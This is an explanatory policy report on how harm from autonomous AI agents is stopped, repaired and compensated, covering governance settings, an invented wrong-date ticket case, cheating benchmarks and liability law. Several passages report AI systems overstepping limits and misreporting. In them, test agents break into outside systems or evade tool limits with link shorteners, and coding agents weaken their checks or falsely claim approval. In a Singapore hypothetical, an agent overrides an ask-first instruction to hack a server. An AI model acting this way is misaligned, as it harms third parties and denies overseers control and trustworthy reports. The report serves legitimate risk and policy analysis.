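# Stopping, repairing and compensating harm caused by autonomous AI agents

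## What agents do, how they cause harm and what can follow

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies and private users use agents to book travel, answer customers, set prices, write software and move money. Some of these actions go wrong and harm someone, such as a customer who gets the wrong ticket or a shopper who pays an inflated price. The methods for stopping, repairing and compensating such harm come from software engineering, financial regulation, insurance and liability law, and most of them are older than agents. Agents add speed, and often put more companies between the person who gives an instruction and the person affected by the result.

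### The agent and its parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress on a task, the agent acts on its surroundings through its tools, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans again. The report does not count a program without this loop as an agent, however capable its model is.

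The model by itself only produces output such as text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that output into commands, feeds the results back to the model and can hold an action until a person approves it. Other software gives the model memory and access to particular services. When the model produces the words "buy the 9.40 flight", the harness sends the order to the airline.

Technical permissions determine which accounts, files and sums of money an agent can reach, but an agent can stay within them and still do something nobody asked for. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that access to a customer's account does not amount to authority over every traveller on it.

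Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts only products that can work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on their own, change things on a computer and handle loosely worded instructions. Thirty widely used products met these and some further criteria at the end of 2025. Thirteen automate business workflows, twelve are chat applications with tools, and five work mainly through a browser or directly on a user's device. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate, uses a wider definition in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It includes agents that don't run on language models, which matters for trading, where automated systems were in use long before such models.

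### The parties, and why responsibility spreads

The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent into use, and the user is whoever gives it tasks. A private person who runs an agent at home is both deployer and user. The platform is the marketplace, booking system or payment service on which the agent acts. A third party is someone affected by the agent who did not build, deploy or use it.

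There are usually more companies than that, because firms also sell ready-made agents, connectors and single tools. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the company whose name is on the product often did not train the model.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, lists data collection, model training, later adjustment of the model, the surrounding software and the interface as stages that different firms may carry out. An injured person may struggle to prove that any one of these firms caused the harm, which lawyers call the "many hands" problem. If an agent misreads a vague instruction, it may also be unclear whether the user should have written it more carefully or the developer should have built a model that handles vague instructions.

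*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that victims are left with no one to hold accountable because nobody manufactures the finished combination of model, add-on skills and platform. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) leave open whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. They find the question even harder when agents trigger one another's actions.

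The DRCF says that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. That seems right for the ordinary case, in which a known company runs the agent, and it makes the claim that victims have nobody to pursue look too strong. Even so, the DRCF expects that consumers may find it harder to work out which organisation to contact, and Interface adds that people do not always know they are dealing with an agent.

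### Three harms

Three kinds of harm strain these arrangements most. Agents can manipulate markets. For instance, several sellers' pricing agents can adjust to one another's prices and settle well above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Agents can also misrepresent who they are by passing for a human, another firm's agent or a crowd of independent customers. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. Finally, agents can exploit their own users, as when a shopping assistant that earns money from a platform steers people towards products the platform prefers.

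### Five steps after a harm

Once an agent has caused harm, five things can follow. First, someone notices the harm and reports it. If that person has no power over the agent, the report has to be escalated, which means passing it to a person or authority with the power to intervene. Second, someone stops the agent. Third, investigators trace the action to a responsible person or company. Fourth, someone undoes the effects as far as possible. Fifth, the victim receives compensation.

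The order can vary. A shop, for example, may refund a customer long before it knows what went wrong. Recoverability is the degree to which people can restore the state before a harmful action, and how much effort or money that takes. Redress is what an injured person receives, whether correction, reversal, apology or money. Resilience is the ability of an organisation or a society to keep working through a failure and to recover from it. A bank may be resilient even if it can't recover a particular payment.

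Published work on agents covers these steps unevenly. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They followed an action through seven stages, from the permission behind it to the chance to challenge it afterwards. Tool use was clear in 40 documents, some record of the agent's activity in 37, and escalation in 7. Recovery was clear in 2 and partly described in another 38, which typically mentioned rollback without explaining which effects it would reverse. Only 1 document clearly described how a person could challenge an action and get it reviewed, and it was a general design study rather than a description of a working agent.

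One person did the primary coding, and the documents were chosen for their detail rather than as a fair sample. Companies may also have controls they do not publish. The counts therefore measure what an outsider can learn about repair, not how often repair works.

### Forty wrong tickets

An invented case shows how the steps depend on one another. A travel company in Leeds sells places at a choral festival in Porto, and forty customers have paid for a flight on 6 May. At 9.00 one morning in March, the company's agent begins buying the tickets. It enters the date as 06/05, but the airline's booking system puts the month first and issues seats for 5 June. By 9.10 the agent has bought forty tickets at £210 each, a total of £8,400. The airline allows free cancellation for an hour after each purchase, after which the ticket is non-refundable.

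Reid and colleagues call this sort of error semantic divergence, where two organisations' systems attach different meanings to the same field. No alarm goes off, because every purchase succeeded. At 11.40 a customer reads her confirmation and telephones. The clerk who answers cannot suspend the agent and needs half an hour to find the duty manager, who can. By then it is 12.10, two hours after the last chance to cancel for free.

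At 12.15 the manager cuts off the agent's access to the company's payment card. This doesn't recover any of the tickets, but it stops the agent from doing its next job, due at one o'clock, which was to book twenty hotel rooms for the same wrong dates. At £300 a room, that saves £6,000.

Reid and colleagues divide tracing into two questions, on whose authority the agent acted and which step caused the error. The airline can answer the first in minutes, because the agent paid with the company's card. The second takes three weeks to answer, and each firm involved can blame the others. The company's staff had typed the dates with the day first. A software supplier had written the connection to the airline and left out a conversion. The model had processed an ambiguous date without clarification, and the airline's system had accepted one.

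Undoing the purchases takes money and spare seats. A rollback would restore the company's own database to its state at 8.59, but forty people would still have no flight in May. The company therefore has to take compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones it cannot erase. Shi and DiFranzo also use a non-refundable ticket as an example of an action that may need compensation instead of rollback. The airline moves 28 passengers to the right flight for £70 each, a total of £1,960, which fills the flight. The company buys the other twelve seats on another airline for £260 each, a total of £3,120. The repair costs £5,080. The slow report and slow escalation caused much of the difficulty in undoing the purchases, because cancelling in the first hour would have cost nothing.

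The remaining step is compensation. Five of the twelve passengers on the other airline land too late for the opening concert. Each had paid £80 for it, so the bill rises by £400 to £5,480. The company pays its customers and spends the following months trying to recover the money from the software supplier. One of the five is a man whose daughter ordered his ticket. He has no account with the company and no order number, and he has never used the agent. Shi and DiFranzo found the gap in published procedures most severe for people in his position, who delegated nothing and may not be able to find the complaints process.

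### Three settings, and how far an organisation's power reaches

Once the manager knew, the Leeds company could stop its own agent within minutes, but it needed the airline's help to change any tickets. Reid and colleagues build their framework on this difference. They sort uses of agents into three settings according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. It can pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools, read every log and ensure that shutting down one agent also shuts down the agents it has started. The main limit on its control is human attention. Agents can act faster than reviewers can follow, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

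Under federated governance, several organisations share rules, such as a contract or the terms of a marketplace, and each governs only its own agents. An organisation can no longer see everything that happens, because its logs end at its own boundary and are not automatically combined with anyone else's. It also loses the power to reverse a completed deal, because the other side may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed. The organisations can reduce these problems by agreeing on cooling-off periods, common records and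 a shared way of identifying agents, but none can impose these measures on the others.

In open environments, no authority can make everyone register their agents or enforce a shutdown across all of them. An organisation can still switch off its own agent, cap its spending and refuse to deal with unknown parties. But it may be unable to find out who runs the agent it is dealing with, and there is no marketplace to complain to. If a fault spreads through services that many agents share, no single operator can halt it, and Reid and colleagues note that an operator who tried might lack legal cover for the interruption.

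An organisation's power to intervene shrinks from one setting to the next because its off-switches, logs and refunds work only on systems it controls or parties who have agreed to cooperate. It can also lose that power without noticing. For example, a company that designs a customer-service agent for human customers may think it governs the whole system, but it no longer does once a customer sends her own agent.

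Some of the framework's account of open environments is a projection. The framework comes from the research literature and from consultations with a selection of firms. In mid-2026, those firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose and tightly limited what their customer-facing agents could do. But agents already make purchases on the open web, and Mastercard began supporting such payments in Australia in January 2026.

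### Four views on where effort should go

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to use limited money and attention. The prevention view favours safeguards that are in place before an agent acts. A spending limit of £1,000 an hour, for example, would have halted the Leeds agent after four tickets. On the liability view, the law should make developers and deployers pay for the harm their agents cause, which gives those best placed to avoid harm a reason to do so. Supporters of insurance and no-fault compensation want an insurer or a fund to pay victims promptly, without victims first having to prove who was to blame. On the resilience view, some failures will get past every safeguard, so organisations and governments should build the capacity to stop agents, reverse what they have done and carry on working, as well as spending on prevention.

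## The case for putting prevention first

The Leeds company repaired its mistake for £5,480, and all forty customers got to Porto. The case for prevention is that some errors cannot be repaired with money, and others are not discovered in time to repair them.

### Harm that repair cannot reach

A bank can return a payment and an engineer can restore a database from a backup, but some of the harm an AI agent causes is permanent. Nobody can make a stranger forget a medical record that an agent has emailed to him, and research data with no second copy is gone once an agent deletes it. The injured person can then receive only money in place of what they lost. A company that holds back a doubtful action can still take it after a day's delay, but it can't undo a permanent action it has already taken.

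Whether a fault can be reversed affects how much checking is worth paying for. Suppose a check costs £2 of a clerk's time, one action in 1,000 is faulty and the clerk spots half the faulty ones. If the company can fully reverse a fault for £200, each check prevents an average loss of only 10p, so it isn't worth making. The same check is worth making if a fault does £5,000 of permanent damage, because it then prevents an average loss of £2.50.

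Permanent damage seems to be a small share of what goes wrong. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a Reward Hacking in the Wild website that collects public complaints about agents, lists 3,607 reports. An AI model rated 3.4% of them as irreversible or critical harm and 17.1% as hard to recover from. Most of the rest involved a recoverable loss or no real damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted project than a misplaced file, so these percentages describe complaints rather than agents' work as a whole.

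The faster an agent acts, the less time anyone has to limit the damage. The Leeds agent bought forty tickets in ten minutes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Valencia where thirty experts warned that an agent may act faster than a person can review. The supervisor may also see only the final output, even though the error happened several steps earlier.

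A flaw in a model can also turn up in every agent that runs on it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that critical functions depend on a small number of cloud and model providers. They add that financial firms' agents may converge on similar strategies without contact between them, which could move markets faster than human herding does. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in a July 2026 incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during a test had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Because these agents were exchanging messages, the attack is better evidence of how far bad behaviour can spread than of identical copies failing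 independently.

Some victims may never learn what happened. Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI disclosed that attack, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others, in which the company later found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) states that it has notified everyone affected. A smaller company without such records, or without the staff to search them, might not have discovered the intrusions or known whom to notify.

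Finally, a company can pay out no more than its assets and insurance allow. Victims bear any loss above that, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to prevent it. It is uncertain how large the worst losses from agents could become. Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke's *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* analyses 25,400 coding-agent sessions from Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI. The costliest 1% of sessions account for 20% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. Two curves fit the data best. In one, a Pareto distribution, losses become rarer by the same factor each time their size doubles. In the other, a Pareto distribution with a cutoff, very large losses become rare much more quickly. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest would typically cost about $760,000 on the first curve and about $10,000 on the second. Neither sum would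 ruin a large firm, but coding sessions are a poor guide to the harm an agent could do with a payment system or a power grid.

### Who wants action earlier

EU lawmakers built the AI Act largely on this reasoning. Developers must show that high-risk systems are safe before anyone uses them, either by meeting set standards or by submitting the systems to a national authority for testing. Reed and colleagues report that Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority's 2026 Mills Review warned that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible for a decision that a firm has delegated to an agent.

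Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event is becoming less useful for managing risk. Regulators normally learn from one firm's failure what to require of the others. But an agent's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, and it is hard to tell from one breach whether the same agent will repeat it. The Valencia experts want developers to model threats and trace possible chains of failure "before sign-off rather than only after incidents occur".

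Safety researchers and company leaders have made similar appeals. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse and that governments should act before models learn to hide deception (*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Kapoor and Narayanan connect his appeal with a concern that safety work is not keeping up with what AI can do (*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026).

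The argument from unpredictability is also a problem for prevention. If nobody can foresee what an agent will do, it is hard to design the right safeguard, and Reed and colleagues accept that identifying risks in advance becomes harder. This favours safeguards that work even when nobody predicted the particular mistake.

### The tools and what they cost

Testing before release depends heavily on prediction. Testers give an agent tasks in a simulation of its working environment, run each task several times because the results vary, and examine what the agent did. This can keep a model with a common fault off the market, but it costs money, delays the release, and covers only the situations the testers thought of. For example, a developer can document known biases in a model's training data, but Reed and colleagues doubt that it can predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt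 and one in London. Tests can also cause harm. All four intrusions that Anthropic disclosed took place during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

Narrow permissions can prevent harms that nobody predicted. An agent that can read a customer database but not change it can't corrupt the records, whatever goes wrong in its planning. The drawback is that the agent can do less, so some work is left undone or falls to staff. Permissions also don't prevent harmful actions that fall within them, such as buying a ticket for the wrong date, and agents can find ways around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

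Spending limits cap a loss even when nobody knows its cause, and exchanges apply comparable limits to automated traders. A limit of £1,000 an hour would have stopped the Leeds agent after four tickets, but it would also have made a correct order for forty take more than nine hours, during which the fare might have risen. A limit on each agent doesn't cap the total, since ten agents could spend £10,000 an hour between them. Nor does it prevent harms that involve no spending, such as leaking a file.

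A company can also decline to deploy an agent at all, or deploy it only for some customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Withholding a product prevents all the harm its customers would have caused with it, but they also lose its benefits. It does not protect anyone from what the developer's own agents do in-house. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers.

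### Whether approvers keep checking

Human approval is meant to preserve most of the benefit of using an agent, because staff review only the consequential actions and the agent does the rest on its own. In one case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says the cases it disclosed had minimal real-world impact, but a brief review could stop actions like these.

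Human review causes delays and adds wage costs, and its effectiveness depends on the reviewer's attention. Someone who handles 300 requests in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. If one request in 1,000 is faulty, that person will see a faulty one about every three working days, after approving hundreds of good ones, and is unlikely to read it as carefully as the first.

The evidence for approval fatigue is indirect. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will stop exercising independent judgement and rubber-stamp what the AI suggests, and they cite research on over-reliance on AI. Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent's confident account of its work can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Their work makes approval fatigue plausible but doesn't establish how many requests a person can handle before the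 checks become worthless, which a company would need to know to staff the job.

According to Jenkins and colleagues, a useful reviewer must understand the situation, have the authority and technical power to intervene, and have a procedure to follow when something looks wrong. A clerk who sees only "book 40 seats, 06/05" and a green button lacks most of this. Companies can make useful review more likely by asking for approval less often, and only for actions that are expensive or permanent, though someone must decide in advance which actions those are.

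Software also has to enforce the approval. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found real sessions in which coding agents added work to the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. An instruction to ask first would not have stopped these agents.

### How much misconduct remains

Recent tests show large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free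 up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Across 20 models, the average share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both averaged 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 8.0%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance.

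Anthropic reports progress on a related problem: keeping agents inside sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments meant to keep them away from other systems. The company says Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests, and was also better at finding software vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

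Test results like these are useful for choosing a model, but they don't predict how often a deployed agent will cause harm. They can overstate the rate because testers write scenarios that give agents an opportunity to misbehave, which many real jobs don't, and because deployers add their own permissions and approvals. They can also understate it, since a model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Tests can also miss misbehaviour that does occur. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

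Records of real work provide more direct evidence. Zhang examined about 8,600 coding sessions, using an AI model to judge each one. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as damage that would be difficult to reverse. In a public collection of 4,990 sessions, about 95 (1.9%) contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission. In 3,671 sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works, the rate was 0.0%. A single rate for all deployed agents would hide this difference.

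The rate of misconduct also depends on the unit being counted. In a document covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports some kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one output from the model. If each session contained 200 completions, misconduct could still occur in up to 2% of sessions.

### What gets past the safeguards

Critics of a prevention-first approach can accept all this progress and still object that each extra safeguard blocks more useful work, while some misconduct always gets through. In *Every Model Cheats*, for example, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four. Reed and colleagues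 likewise say that governance in general can reduce risk but not eliminate it. On this view, money used to prevent the last few per cent of misconduct might do more good in recovery.

Supporters of prevention reply that the last few per cent may contain the worst cases. Scheurer and colleagues point out that developers mostly test for and train against common failures that do little harm, so total harm can grow even as misconduct becomes rarer. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 small errors a year, which cost £10 each, and cause one disaster, which costs £50,000. If the company prevents 900 of the small errors, its error count falls by about 90% but its losses fall by only 15%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's related worry that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat no more often.

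The reply is convincing where the worst harm cannot be repaired afterwards. But it also means that a falling rate of misconduct is weak evidence of safety, including when a developer cites it as proof that prevention is working. Safeguards would have to concentrate on the few actions that could do severe and lasting damage, even if that left many small errors in place. If a buyer can cancel a ticket free of charge within the hour, for example, requiring approval for the purchase may well be more of a burden than the mistakes it prevents.

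## The case for making developers and deployers liable

Supporters of liability would let the companies that build and run AI agents make most of the decisions about which actions deserve an expensive safeguard, and would make those companies pay when they decide wrongly. These companies usually know their own agents better than a regulator does. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, describes liability as a "stick" that also compensates victims.

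The argument for liability depends on how often victims would sue successfully. Suppose a company sells an AI personal assistant that breaks into other people's systems ten times a year and does £10,000 of damage each time. A monitoring tool that would prevent all ten break-ins costs £40,000 a year. If the company never pays for the damage, it has no financial reason to buy the tool. If it pays for all the damage, buying the tool saves it £60,000 a year. But if only two of the ten victims manage to find the company, sue it and win, the company expects to pay £20,000 a year, so it still has no financial reason to buy the tool.

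### Existing law or new law

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing law is good enough and would be more effective than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A general duty to pay for careless damage has one clear advantage over a rulebook, because nobody has to predict what agents will be able to do next year.

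Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, shares the aim but doubts that existing law can achieve it. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Weil has warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

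Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, takes a position between the two. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, could already support claims over agents. He said the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could too, but urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care.

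### A break-in nobody ordered

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses a hypothetical break-in to show how far existing law reaches. A working group of more than twenty people from law firms, universities, government and companies analysed the case.

Alice asks her personal assistant, an AI agent sold by Company Y, to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack prolongs the outage, which costs Z money. It also makes other customers' files public, and thieves use the leaked data to steal some of those customers' identities.

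Alice had told the agent to ask her before any high-impact action. Its written reasoning shows that it labeled the hack high-impact but went ahead without asking because she would be asleep and the class might fill up. Company Y warns in its terms of use that the agent may do unexpected things, and makes the user responsible for them.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a similar case in Australia. A man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another person off the list.

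Z and its customers could try to sue Alice, Company Y, the developer of the agent's model, or the supplier of its browser tool. Z's customers have no contract with any of these four, so they need a claim that doesn't require one.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove every element of the claim, starting with a duty of care. In Singapore, this means showing that the damage was foreseeable and that the relationship with the defendant was close enough. Company Y has never dealt with Z, and a duty to Z might amount to a duty to everyone with a server. The working group suggested that the duty could extend to those whom a security flaw predictably affects, because companies intend their agents for use at scale and people already expect companies to fix such flaws. Many courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, which is most of what Z suffered.

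The next element is breach, or failure to take reasonable care. The model's developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could have warned Company Y of any remaining weaknesses. Company Y could have tested how often the agent ignored requests to ask before acting. The claim against the browser tool's supplier is weak because the tool worked as designed. The claim against Alice is also weak, because the group thought the law should hold her only to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She gave a sensible instruction, and watching the agent all night would have defeated the purpose of using it.

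Breach is hard to establish because nobody has settled how much testing or monitoring is reasonable. Published comparisons of models, such as Gray Swan's, may help, because a company will find it hard to defend giving a card number to one of the models that cheat most.

Z must then prove causation by showing that the missing safeguard would have prevented the hack. Suppose Company Y argues that Alice should have worded her instruction more strictly. The agent's written reasoning suggests that stricter wording would have made no difference, because the agent understood the instruction and overrode it. But an agent's written reasoning is unreliable, so a court may give it little weight.

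Finally, the loss must not be too remote, which depends on what the defendant could have foreseen. The working group treated foreseeability as a separate hard problem.

### When nobody could have foreseen the act

The group distinguished three things a defendant might foresee: that the agent could do harm at all, what type of harm it could do, and exactly how it would do it. A negligence claim generally requires the first two but not the third. For example, a firm that deploys a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other users' accounts. But the firm would expect that the agent could lose people money, if only through bad trades, and that may be enough to make the firm liable for the theft.

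The result therefore depends on how broadly a judge describes the type of harm. If the harm to Alice is "financial loss", Company Y should have foreseen it, since the agent had access to a payment card. If it is "identity theft from strangers whose files were on a hacked server", Company Y has a much better defence. The group thought it could be argued that hacking a cloud company was an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books classes.

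Some members replied that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies that release them have foreseen and accepted the risk of unexpected harm. They added that how much freedom an agent has is a design choice. Taken literally, the first argument makes every possible loss foreseeable and removes the limit that the foreseeability test is supposed to set. It is more persuasive when limited to kinds of harm that are already known. A developer can hardly call a break-in unforeseeable now that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, before those disclosures.

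Some harms will still occur that nobody foresaw, and if every company took proper care, the victim bears the loss unless legislators decide otherwise. The group suggested considering how clearly companies had disclosed the risks, who profits from the agent, how reasonable it was to rely on it and what insurance exists, but it made no recommendation. Its members included employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, as well as academics and private lawyers, which may partly explain why it didn't settle on an answer.

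### Defective products and dangerous activities

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the September hearing, called agents "a product" and said their makers should pay when reckless design causes serious damage.

US courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in Garcia v. Character.AI allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. That ruling did not decide whether the developer was liable. The same claim would fail in Singapore, because the country's narrow product liability rules don't cover losses from AI.

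Even where software counts as a product, Z has to identify a defect. One break-in doesn't prove that an agent is less safe than it should be, because every current model misbehaves occasionally. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, so the parties would repeat much of the argument about reasonable care. Product liability also may not cover Z's loss, since it developed mainly for injuries and damaged property.

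Some scholars would apply an older form of strict liability, which covers activities that are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people are careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for applying it to frontier AI development, which it compares to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. The Singapore group discussed the 1868 English case of Rylands v Fletcher, in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water, while others were wary of calling agents dangerous things.

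Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. A rule about uncommon activities fits a booking assistant especially poorly. Testing powerful new models is more like using dynamite, because few companies do it and it led to several of the 2026 break-ins.

### Treating the agent as an employee

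If a human assistant had broken into Z's office to fetch Alice's card, Z could have sued the assistant's employer. Under a doctrine that US lawyers call *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Some scholars want to apply the same rule to AI agents.

The claim may fail at its first element because, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so strictly speaking it can't commit a tort. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed one. LawAI objects that forcing an agent's actions into human categories may hide important differences, and suggests that courts would reason better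 if the law dealt with AI systems in their own right.

If a court accepts the comparison with employment, it must then decide whether Alice or Company Y is the employer. Alice gave the order, but Company Y decided what the agent could do and how it would respond to obstacles. An employer can also avoid liability for acts that have nothing to do with the job, but that defence looks weak here because the agent broke in to finish its task.

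### Why hacking law may not apply

The clearest gap is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover damage that the intruder did not intend, but the access must still be intentional. Alice intended to join a class and Company Y intended to sell an assistant, so neither intended the break-in. The agent chose to break in, but under the law it can't commit a crime.

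Victims can also bring civil claims under the Act, but they first have to prove a violation, so they face the same obstacle. The Act rules out civil claims for negligent software design, which is the complaint Z would most naturally make against a developer.

The gap covers only break-ins that nobody requested. Someone who tells an agent to break into a server has the necessary intent, and the written instruction is good evidence of it. For unrequested break-ins, Weil's warning holds for this statute but is less certain for tort law as a whole. Most of the Singapore group thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases involving agents, although victims would face serious practical difficulties. Bessent and Sacks's position is therefore strong for ordinary mistakes by a known company, but much weaker for an unprompted attack on a stranger.

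### What US legislators have done

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They can no longer defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they keep their other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In Alice's case, Company Y could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence in a Californian court, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the hack. Z would still have to prove every element of negligence.

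The AI Agent Accountability Act is meant to address the gap in hacking law. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the bill on 1 October 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the tests in more detail. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause damage. Roll Call describes the operator's test more simply, as reckless deployment. The US attorney general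 and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

A "should have known" standard would help Z against a careless developer, since it is much easier to prove than intent. Alice would almost certainly not be held liable. But if the developer took reasonable precautions and the agent got past them, Z would still lose.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposes to go further. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the American measures, hers would most clearly help Z if everyone had been careful, but it is also the furthest from becoming law. Trahan released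 it on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill.

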